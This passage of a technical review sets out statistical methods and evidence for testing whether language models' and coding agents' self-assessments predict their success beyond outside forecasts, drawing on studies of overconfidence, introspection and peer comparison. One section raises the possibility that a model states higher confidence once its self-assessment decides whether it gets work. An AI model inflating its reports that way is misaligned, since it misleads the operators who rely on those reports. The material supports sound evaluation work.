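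The AUC gain on held-out tasks is still worth reporting with an interval. Enserro and Miller (2025) found in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* that the usual intervals, based on a normal distribution, work only when the added predictor is strong. They recommend the percentile bootstrap, which recalculates the gain in many resampled datasets and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

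### Too few tasks

With 100 tasks in the same proportions as the 1,000, the likelihood-ratio statistic falls from 35.5 to about 3.6. The threshold is still 5.99, so the operator can't reject the null hypothesis, although the self-assessment is as informative as before. If these proportions were the true probabilities, a random sample of 100 tasks would give a significant result only about 37% of the time. The operator would need around 280 tasks for an 80% chance, according to the previous section's rule.

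That rule assumes the outside forecast measures difficulty without error. Allowing for a noisy forecast prevents false positives but requires more tasks. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated this for a predictor that correlates at 0.7 with the quantity being controlled for. The table shows roughly how many observations they needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real contribution.

| True partial correlation | Control measured perfectly | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
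|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Tens of thousands |

A partial correlation measures how strongly the predictor is related to the outcome after accounting for the control. The self-assessment in the 1,000-task example has a partial correlation of about 0.17. Adding stated confidence to another model's difficulty ratings improved pseudo-R² by 0.01, which would correspond to a partial correlation of about 0.12. An operator with one crude difficulty rating may therefore need thousands of tasks to show that a self-assessment contains information beyond difficulty.

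Small samples can also produce false positives when the regression has many predictors. Chen and colleagues simulated adding one useless predictor to 15 others. The likelihood-ratio test had a false-positive rate of 10% with 90 cases, 6.7% with 180 and 5.5% with 960. An operator with few tasks and many outside predictors should combine the predictors into a single out-of-fold forecast before running the test.

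### Graders that share the model's mistakes

Suppose a language model writes the code for the operator's contracts and then grades its own code. If it misread a requirement, it may be confident in the code and also mark it as correct.

For example, a model might give a self-assessment of 0.9 on 400 tasks and 0.6 on another 100, with code that works on 80% of the tasks in each group. If the grader passes half of the faulty code in the first group and none in the second, the recorded success rates are 90% and 80%. The self-assessment then appears to add information, and with 500 tasks the difference is statistically significant.

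Santilli, Goliński and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that grading errors unrelated to the confidence score add noise and can pull its AUC towards 0.5, but don't favour any method. If the errors correlate with the score, they bias the AUC, and more data won't remove the bias. The researchers compared seven grading rules and found that rules based on text overlap made answer length look competitive with proper confidence measures. When language models graded the answers, length ranked last. Language-model grades also agreed best with human grades on 450 answers, but the researchers warn against using the same model to grade answers and to supply the confidence score.

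Strict grading can distort a comparison between confidence methods. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), an exact-match rule accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. This favoured methods that gave low confidence to the rejected answers. When a language model does the grading, averaging several runs reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

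Exact matching is safer for numbers and multiple-choice letters. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that response length can't bias an exact-match grader unless the grader marks every response it can't read as wrong and long responses are harder to read.

The best check is for people to regrade a random sample of answers at each level of self-assessment, without seeing the self-assessment or the original grade. The sample should include answers the grader marked correct, because rechecking only those marked wrong would miss wrong answers that the grader accepted. If the grader's error rates differ between high and low self-assessments, the operator should correct the grades before running the regression.

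### Self-assessments that affect decisions

A model might answer differently once its self-assessment decides whether it gets a contract. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the wording of prompts but attached no consequences to the answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with cues about attitude raised models' stated confidence and weakened its relationship with their output probabilities. Stated confidence can therefore rise without a matching change inside the model. The operator should collect the test record with the same prompt and stated stakes as in actual use, and check regularly whether the answers drift upwards or β2 falls.

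Acting on self-assessments can also change the outcomes. If the operator assigns a human reviewer whenever the model gives a low self-assessment, those tasks may succeed more often. The self-assessment would then look uninformative, or even get a negative coefficient, because reviewers prevented failures it had predicted.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the actions of college advisers at Georgia State University, such as recommending career counselling, were related to students' later results beyond what an algorithm could predict from the available data. Five kinds of action were. But an action can be related to results because the adviser chose the right students, because the action affected them, or both. The researchers proved that observational data alone can't establish that an adviser targeted an action expertly.

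If the operator also declines tasks with low self-assessments, the record will not contain their outcomes. The operator can solve both problems by accepting a small random share of tasks regardless of self-assessment, giving them no extra help, and running the regression on those tasks alone.

### When the regression has the wrong form

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of success change linearly with the log-odds of each forecast. Suppose the outside forecast takes the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but the true success rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The AI model's self-assessment is 0.2 for the first group and 0.5 for the other two. The regression will give the self-assessment a weight of 1 and the outside forecast a weight of 0, although anyone could have worked out the self-assessment from the outside forecast.

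A more flexible recalibration of the outside forecast would fix this example. Alur and colleagues offer a check that needs no formula for the relationship. Their ExpertTest works as follows:

1. Choose L separate pairs of items, with the external information X as similar as possible within each pair.
2. Calculate the loss of the expert's predictions on these items, for example their average squared error.
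3. For each pair, toss a coin and swap the two predictions if it lands heads. Calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat the third step K times. The p-value is essentially the share of these swapped datasets whose loss is lower than the original, with ties broken at random.

In the example above, two tasks with the same outside forecast also have the same self-assessment, so swapping changes nothing and the false result disappears. If the self-assessment contains extra information, most swaps that change the loss will increase it. In the 1,000-task example, pairing tasks at random within each row of the table would give about 64 swaps that increase the loss and 29 that reduce it, and the p-value would usually be below 0.001.

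#### The emergency-room study

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. The prediction was the physician's decision to admit or discharge the patient. The outcome was positive if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and readmitted within 30 days. X consisted of the nine patient characteristics used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk.

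The physicians admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions matched the outcome 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have matched the outcome 79% of the time, but it would have missed 27% of those who needed care, compared with about 1% for the physicians.

The table shows the results for 1,000 swapped datasets. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients differ in both the physician's decision and the outcome, so most swaps have no effect.

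| Pairs | Pairs with different X | Swaps that increase the loss | Swaps that reduce it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 265 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics, 44 swaps of the physicians' decisions within a pair would have changed their accuracy, and 42 of those would have made the decisions worse. The physicians were therefore using information that no algorithm could get from those nine characteristics. They may have considered whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

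#### The error bound and its limits

When the null hypothesis is true, the chance of getting a p-value of α or less is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

The last term becomes negligible with enough swapped datasets. The middle term accounts for imperfect pairs, whose items differ in X. Given the two predictions in a pair, the null hypothesis implies some probability that they would be matched to the items as observed rather than swapped. This probability is exactly 1/2 if the items have the same X, and ε is its largest departure from 1/2 across all the pairs.

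Even a small mismatch weakens this guarantee. With 500 pairs, ε = 0.001 and K = 1,000, the upper bound on the false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level is 44%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the bound no longer rules out a serious problem. Using fewer pairs allows closer matches but gives the test less power.

ExpertTest is a poor choice when X is an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, because hardly any tasks will be close on all of them. For such data, Alur and colleagues suggest more sophisticated independence tests, or comparing the accuracy of predictors trained with and without the expert's forecast. The operator can also pair tasks by a single outside forecast, but a positive result then shows only that the self-assessment adds information beyond that forecast. Pairing doesn't fix noisy ratings either, since two tasks with the same rating may still differ in difficulty.

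### What a null result can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the self-assessment adds nothing. Bulut tested whether signals from early in a model's reasoning improved on an outside forecast based on the problem's difficulty level, topic and text. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut describes this as no detected gain and says it doesn't establish equivalence, because the interval includes gains large enough to be useful.

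Similarly, if the operator with 100 tasks still estimated β2 at 0.46, the 95% interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.99. The self-assessment might be useless, or it might deserve the weight of a calibrated forecast based on entirely separate evidence. For a useful negative result, the operator should decide in advance how large an improvement would be worth having, then collect enough tasks for the interval to exclude it. For example, if a larger record gave an upper limit of 0.07 for β2, the improvement in log loss could be at most about a fortieth of that in the 1,000-task example.

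Even a precise null result applies only to the outside forecast, prompt and tasks in the test. The self-assessment may still be informative on its own, and could help someone who lacks the operator's outside forecast. A finer scale or a different prompt might also reveal differences between tasks that had received the same self-assessment. The operator would need to test the new answers on fresh tasks, because if several prompts are tried on the same record, one is likely to look useful by chance.

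## Telling the model's own knowledge from shared difficulty

In the 1,000-task example, the self-assessment improved the external forecast, but it may only have added another estimate of how hard each task was. A positive coefficient doesn't show whether the improvement came from that estimate or from the model's knowledge of itself.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) shows why a test of self-knowledge needs a second model for comparison. It compared models' stated confidence about facts with how famous the subject was and with whether the model had known the fact when first asked. Among obscure subjects, confidence did not correlate with fame (−0.005) but did correlate with knowing the fact (0.134). The paper interprets this as weak but genuine introspective access. However, some obscure facts are probably easier than others for every model, so a different model's confidence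 might have predicted the first model's knowledge just as well.

Researchers who want to predict the success of one model, the target, can use a second model, the peer, in three ways. They can replace the target's confidence with the peer's, control for the peer's actual results, or look only at items on which the two models' results differ.

### The swap test

A swap test replaces the self-assessment with the peer's confidence. The peer can state its own chance of success or forecast the target's. In the 1,000-task example, adding the self-assessment lowered log loss by 0.018. If a peer's confidence lowered it by 0.016, the operator could get nearly all of the improvement without asking the target. A stricter version keeps the peer's confidence in the regression and tests whether adding the self-assessment still improves the predictions.

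A peer can win simply by being a better judge of difficulty. Running the swap in both directions helps with this. For models A and B, the average self-advantage is

½ × [(A predicting A + B predicting B) − (A predicting B + B predicting A)]

where each term is an AUC. A model that judges all questions better raises one term inside each pair of round brackets, so its superiority largely cancels. In the Llama–Qwen swap by Xiao and colleagues, where the predictors saw only the question, this average is 0.013, or about one standard error.

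In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change their own answers or another model's. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage in predicting themselves. They concluded that a predictor's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

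#### Similar peers

A target model can also outperform external predictors just because no other model resembles it as closely as it resembles itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested for this with 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They measured each model's preference between two sentences from the probabilities it gave them, and also asked it which sentence was better English. They then correlated every model's answers with every model's probabilities, including its own.

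If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and their answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched each other's. Across all pairs, the correlation between one model's answers and the other's probabilities was higher when the models were more similar. With similarity held constant, answers correlated 0.05 more strongly with an unrelated model's probabilities than with the model's own, the opposite of what we would expect if models could introspect. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even with random word sequences that have no correct continuation for models to agree on.

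This objection also applies to earlier findings that fine-tuned models predict themselves better than others do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position: models have an advantage because they share their own learned abstractions, but this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of how they work. An advantage from similarity still gives the operator useful information beyond shared difficulty, though a sibling model might provide it too.

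#### A positive result from explanations

The best evidence for a self-advantage in a swap test comes from explanations rather than confidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes/no judgement and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's judgement on a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the second model's errors, depending on which model wrote them.

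The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same judgement. In all five model families, the original explanations removed a larger share of the prediction errors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Since roughly a third of predictions were wrong without an explanation, an advantage of 3 points raises accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning a model writes before answering, but the Gemma models, which don't write any, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

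Holding the original judgement fixed means the explanation can't be merely revealing the answer. A similar model's explanation could still be just as informative, because Mayne and colleagues deliberately excluded peers from the same family. Each peer also explained its own judgement, which it may have reached by different criteria. The result therefore shows that explanations contain information specific to a model or its close relatives, though an outsider studying the model might also be able to find it.

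### Controlling for the peer's results

A peer's confidence is only its opinion of a task, while its result shows whether the task was hard for it. Adding that result to the regression gives

log-odds of success = α + β1·L(f1) + β2·L(f2) + β3·(peer's result)

where f1 is the outside forecast, f2 is the self-assessment, and the peer's result is 1 or 0. With several peers, the operator can use the share that succeeded. If β2 falls to zero, the self-assessment contained no detectable information beyond the outside forecast and the difficulty revealed by the peers.

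Within each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar calculated the partial correlation between a model's self-predictions and its behaviour across conditions, such as different school subjects. They controlled for the average behaviour of other models. The correlation was 0.04 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.14) when the model saw only a description of the situation, and 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) when it saw the exact test questions.

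The second result is positive, but Blandfort and Pawar call it "necessary but not sufficient" for self-knowledge, because a model can notice something in the questions that the average of the other models misses. Their swap test suggests that this accounts for much of the result. On average, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

A null result also means little if there was nothing specific to the model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there was with

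model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average for its peers, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, about 44% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The share was only about 4% for success on academic questions, because models mostly had difficulty with the same subjects. It was as high as 97% for whether agents followed company policies. These shares are upper limits on what a model could know about itself, since it may be unable to report some of its stable tendencies.

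### Looking only at disagreements

If two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, a signal that predicts one model's success will also predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this overlap can hide knowledge specific to the target model, so they tested predictions on the questions where exactly one of the two models was right.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of the five datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

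For each target model, the researchers trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and the others used activations from its peers and an embedding model. The comparison therefore tests what information the activations contain, not whether a model can use that information when asked about itself.

On the full test sets, the target's own probe had little or no advantage over peer probes. Gemma's own probe was ahead by about 0.02 in AUC on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they may just represent the questions better. In mathematics, peer probes matched or outperformed the target's own.

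On the disagreements, all three models' own probes had a statistically significant advantage on all three factual datasets, but none had one in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues then added Qwen3-32B, a larger model, as both a target and a peer. The table shows each target's own-probe lead over the best peer probe in AUC on disagreements, averaged over the model's layers.

| Target | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH |
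|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

All the differences on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's was. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's attempt to recall the fact.

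GSM1K has too few disagreements to support firm conclusions. Each pair of the smaller models had between 142 and 216, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04 or more.

#### Can the restriction create the advantage?

When exactly one model is right, the peer's result is the opposite of the target's. A probe on the peer's activations that detects whether the *peer* will be right therefore scores worse at predicting whether the target will be. Ashuach and colleagues avoided training probes on these disagreements alone, because a probe could learn to exploit the reversal, but the reversal still affects the test.

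For example, suppose there are 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. The target and the peer each answer 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones correctly, and among questions of the same difficulty, their results are unrelated. Each probe gives a question either a high or a low score. The target's probe detects only difficulty, with some errors. The peer's probe detects difficulty and also provides a little information about whether the peer answers correctly.

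| Share of questions given a high score | Easy, peer right | Easy, peer wrong | Hard, peer right | Hard, peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probe | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Peer's probe | 82% | 72% | 28% | 18% |

Both probes give a high score to 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, so each predicts the target with an AUC of 0.68 on the full set.

The models disagree on 320 questions. The target is right on 160 of these and the peer is right on the other 160, and each set is half easy and half hard. The target's probe gives a high score to half of the questions the target got right and half of those it got wrong, so its AUC is 0.50. The peer's probe gives a high score to 45% of the questions the target got right and 55% of those it got wrong, so its AUC is 0.45. The target's probe appears to have an advantage of 0.05 even though it contains no information specific to the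 target.

The restriction can therefore create an advantage as large as those in the table. However, the penalty arises only if the peer's activations contain information about the peer's own result. Each model in the study was both a target and a peer, so if the penalty explains the results, at least some of the models have information about themselves. The penalty would still make that information look more valuable than it is. If the target's probe in the small case were as informative about the target as the peer's probe is about the peer, the advantage would be 0.10 on the disagreements but only 0.03 on the full set.

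A different effect could favour both models' own probes without either having any information about itself. When exactly one model is right and their results are otherwise unrelated,

odds that it was the target = (target's odds of success) / (peer's odds of success)

If difficulty affects both models' odds of success equally, it cancels out on the questions where only one of them is right. But suppose model A succeeds on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, while model B succeeds on 60% and 40%. When only one model is right, it is usually A on easy questions and B on hard ones. If A's activations also track difficulty better than B's, probes trained on them will predict A's success better than probes trained on B's activations. They will predict B's success less well, because they more reliably give high scores to easy questions, where B was usually the model that got it wrong. Each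 model's success is then predicted better from its own activations, even if the probes detect only difficulty.

This second effect would give B's own probe an AUC below 0.5. The published figures imply that the targets' own probes had AUCs of roughly 0.48 to 0.57 on factual disagreements, so the effect probably contributed little there. It may matter more in mathematics, where the best peer probe for Llama had an implied AUC of only about 0.39 on the MATH disagreements. This suggests that difficulty was still affecting the scores, in the wrong direction.

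Ashuach and colleagues consider whether the factual advantage might come from a shift in the data, since disagreements tend to involve harder questions. They argue that a shift would weaken all the probes equally, whereas the peer probes lost more accuracy. This argument doesn't address reversed results, which affect the peer's probe more. In the small case, the target's probe falls from 0.68 to 0.50 and the peer's from 0.68 to 0.45, which is the same pattern they cite as evidence of privileged knowledge.

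A safer comparison uses all the questions and controls for the peer's result. The operator can calculate each probe's AUC separately on questions the peer got right and questions it got wrong. In the small case, the target's probe has an AUC of 0.632 in both groups and the peer's probe has 0.619, so the false advantage shrinks from 0.05 to 0.013. Until someone reanalyses the data this way, the factual result is reasonable evidence that activations contain some model-specific information, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

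### Confidence shared across 20 models

Moran and Whiting studied models' stated self-assessments rather than their activations. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific coding. Each model answered yes or no before attempting each question.

To measure how much the models' confidence had in common, the researchers assumed that each model said yes when its hidden level of confidence was above its own threshold and no when it was below. Under this assumption, two models can agree about which questions are harder even if one says yes much more often. A single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in hidden confidence on general knowledge questions and 48% on academic questions. The legal questions had two factors of similar size, and the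 method's assumptions failed on most of the mathematics and coding data.

The shared factor was only a moderate guide to which questions were hard. On general knowledge, it correlated at 0.59 with the corresponding factor for the models' results. The correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all models succeeded, nearly all failed, or nearly all gave the same confidence answer. Some of that drop is expected, because removing the extremes leaves less variation to predict.

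#### Pairwise calibration

Moran and Whiting then tested whether differences in confidence between two models matched differences in their results. If Claude predicts it can answer a question and Gemini predicts it can't, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to get it right. For each pair of models, they compared the two sets of differences across all questions using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Both models predict success on a question that looks easy to both, so taking the difference mostly cancels shared difficulty.

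The average τ was above zero but very small, at 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on the MATH dataset. If a model says yes about half the time and succeeds about half the time, a τ of 0.04 means roughly that, on questions of equal difficulty, it says yes 4 percentage points more often when it is going to be right than when it is going to be wrong.

Even these small values may not reflect knowledge of particular questions. A model that is better overall and says yes more often will produce a positive τ against a weaker, less confident model. In comparisons between models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. But the test used a single yes/no answer per question, so it could have missed information that a finer scale would reveal.

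#### Solving the problem to judge confidence

The exception for MATH came mainly from comparing reasoning models with other models. The median τ was 0.129 for these mixed pairs, while pairs of the same type showed no statistically significant relationship. Moran and Whiting found that many reasoning models were solving the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. They could do this because the prompt asked for a brief explanation before the yes/no answer.

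They counted a response as inline solving if it had at least three of five features: phrases such as "therefore", mathematical notation, words such as "substitute", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to measure the rule's accuracy, but they checked samples by hand and found a large difference between reasoning models and other models.

Moran and Whiting don't count inline solving as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. An answer obtained this way may still be useful to the operator, but it is a prediction made after an attempt, so the outside forecast should use an attempt too, either the target's or a peer's. Inline solving may also take nearly as much compute as doing the task. The operator can check for it by reading a sample of responses and comparing the tokens used for the self-assessment with those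 used for the attempt.

### Being beaten is not being encompassed

In a separate analysis, Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per benchmark the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict success. They compared this with the consensus, the average of one yes/no answer from each model. They also trained a simple classifier on surface features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before its confidence answer. The table shows the AUCs.

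| Questions | Target | Own confidence | Consensus | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
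| Scientific coding | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The consensus beat the model's own confidence in six of the seven rows and almost tied in the other. The classifier also beat the model's confidence in four rows, which suggests that a model's written reasoning can contain information that its yes/no answer leaves out.

These AUCs don't show whether a model's own confidence would improve the consensus, because they don't measure how the two scores are correlated. On MATH, GPT-4o's own confidence had an AUC of 0.630 and the consensus had 0.742. Assuming both scores follow normal distributions with equal spread among successes and failures, combining them raises the AUC to about 0.767 if they are uncorrelated within each group. If their correlation within each group is about 0.51, GPT-4o's own confidence adds nothing.

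The regression that would settle this is

log-odds of success = α + β1·L(consensus of the other models) + β2·L(own share of yes answers)

The consensus has to leave out the target model, or it would already contain part of the self-assessment. If none or all of the 20 answers are yes, the log-odds are infinite, so the operator can replace the share k/20 with (k + 0.5)/21, where k is the number of yes answers. Testing β2 = 0 then shows whether the model's own confidence adds information beyond the consensus. With 1,000 questions, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.004 in log loss.

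A positive β2 could still mean only that the target judges difficulty well. To test for information specific to the target, the researchers could add the share of other models that answered correctly, then replace the target's confidence with each peer's in turn, leaving that peer out of the consensus. If the target has such information, its own confidence should improve the prediction more than the peers' confidence does, especially when compared with peers that judge difficulty equally well. Each peer would also need 20 answers per question, because a single yes or no is a noisier measure. For 20 models and 1,000 questions, that is 400,000 calls, or about $8,000 at the study's average cost per call.

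## Evidence on agents predicting task success

Many coding contracts require the model to explore a repository, edit several files and run tests before it submits anything. Researchers have asked agents doing this kind of work to estimate their chances of success before, during and after the task. Most of these studies included no external predictor, so they measured calibration and discrimination but could not test whether the agents' estimates added information beyond such a predictor.

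### Overconfidence before the attempt

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning to keep the models from solving the tasks while estimating. All the models were overconfident, even GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

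*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on longer tasks. It used 100 software problems from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. A separate copy of the model made each forecast. For forecasts before the attempt, it could read the repository but not run code. For forecasts after the attempt, it reviewed the finished patch.

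| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score from always stating the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

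The last row, calculated from the success rates, is the weakest external predictor an operator could use, and it beats all six sets of forecasts. An operator would therefore do better using that predictor than taking the agents' forecasts at face value.

When Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews with Platt scaling, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Always forecasting the overall success rate of 35% would reduce calibration error just as well. If the forecasts follow normal distributions, an AUC of 0.58 means that about two-thirds of the recalibrated forecasts would lie between 29% and 42%. The Brier score would fall from 0.40 to about 0.22, and nearly all of that improvement would come from learning the overall success rate.

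Models are also overconfident when a task combines several skills. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models on 112 questions that each drew on two domains, such as arithmetic and factual knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only proprietary model. Every model averaged above 73% confidence, but none answered more than 54% of the questions correctly. The test used short questions rather than long agent runs, and this experiment had no external predictor.

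Wang concludes that models fail universally at this kind of prediction, based on a custom error measure that ranged from 0.43 to 0.76. The measure takes the gap between confidence and accuracy on each task, then subtracts the gap for one of the two domains alone. If each task's accuracy is a single 0 or 1, even a perfectly calibrated model has a gap of 0.5 on every task where its confidence is 50%. The average overconfidence of at least 19 percentage points is therefore better evidence than the error measure. The preprint also gives inconsistent figures, such as a lowest accuracy of 0.235 in the text and 0.279 in the table.

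### The contract experiment

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row and told it the result of every contract it accepted. All the models remained overconfident, although they could do only half of the tasks. But by the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUC did not improve, so it had become more selective without getting better at ranking the tasks. An operator could also make it more selective by recalibrating its forecasts.

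This experiment cannot show any knowledge specific to one model because of how the researchers chose the tasks. To give every model an even chance, they used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that none had. (They adjusted the selection slightly for GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) Any other model's result would therefore have predicted the outcome perfectly, and no self-assessment could have added to it. A model could have shown that it knew something about itself only on the 676 excluded tasks, where the models' results differed.

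### Confidence during a task

The third experiment used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Ten OpenAI and Claude agents, counting different reasoning settings separately, had up to 70 tool calls per problem and gave a new forecast of their success after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUC rose at first, because their confidence grew quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting point as their confidence caught up on the tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

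Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's dropped from 67% to 47%. The results may differ because the working agent judged its own progress in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, while in this one a separate copy read the partial transcript and looked for signs of confusion.

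These falling forecasts were a poor guide to the outcome. Claude's confidence dropped by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed, so a larger drop was, if anything, associated with success. Only Gemini 3 Pro's AUC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

Checking at a quarter, half and three-quarters of a run also depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows until it ends. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how much this can matter for an external predictor that reads transcripts. Its AUC was 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 at a fixed number of turns that showed it about as much of the run. At the quarter mark, the length of the visible part revealed the final length, which was related to failure.

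### Forecasts beforehand and reviews afterwards

For all three models Kaddour and colleagues tested, forecasts made before the attempt had a higher AUC than reviews of the finished patch. They suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. On one problem, involving a browser's dark mode, the patch failed. The advance forecast had put the chance of success at 45% and correctly identified the main risk, which was that the agent would have to know an exact setting name. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and put the chance at 82%.

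The evidence for a general pattern is weak. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUC was 0.62 beforehand (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). None of the three models' differences was statistically significant. Three independent comparisons would all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, and these were not independent, since the models attempted the same tasks. In Barkan and colleagues' larger experiment, four of the ten agents ranked tasks significantly better after submitting than after their first tool call.

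Models reviewing for bugs gave lower forecasts of success, which improved calibration for every model. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by about the same amount on successes and failures (11 and 12 points), so the new prompt didn't help it distinguish between them. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and its AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This pattern would be expected if the prompt helped Claude distinguish successes from failures, but the difference between the two drops had a p-value of 0.09.

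The study has no external predictor, but it includes a small test on 25 tasks in which two models reviewed their own and each other's patches. GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUC of 0.55 on its own patches and 0.39 on Gemini's. Gemini had an AUC of 0.57 on its own patches and 0.55 on GPT's. The average self-advantage is 0.09, with a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the test is too imprecise to show whether either model has a self-advantage.

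### How tools change confidence

The tools an agent uses can affect how confident it is in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools on questions it got wrong in every setting. On two sets of factual questions, a version trained to use web search had an average confidence of 0.95 and 0.97, up from 0.88 and 0.86 without tools. On three sets of maths problems, a version trained to run code had an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.89, down from 0.97 without tools.

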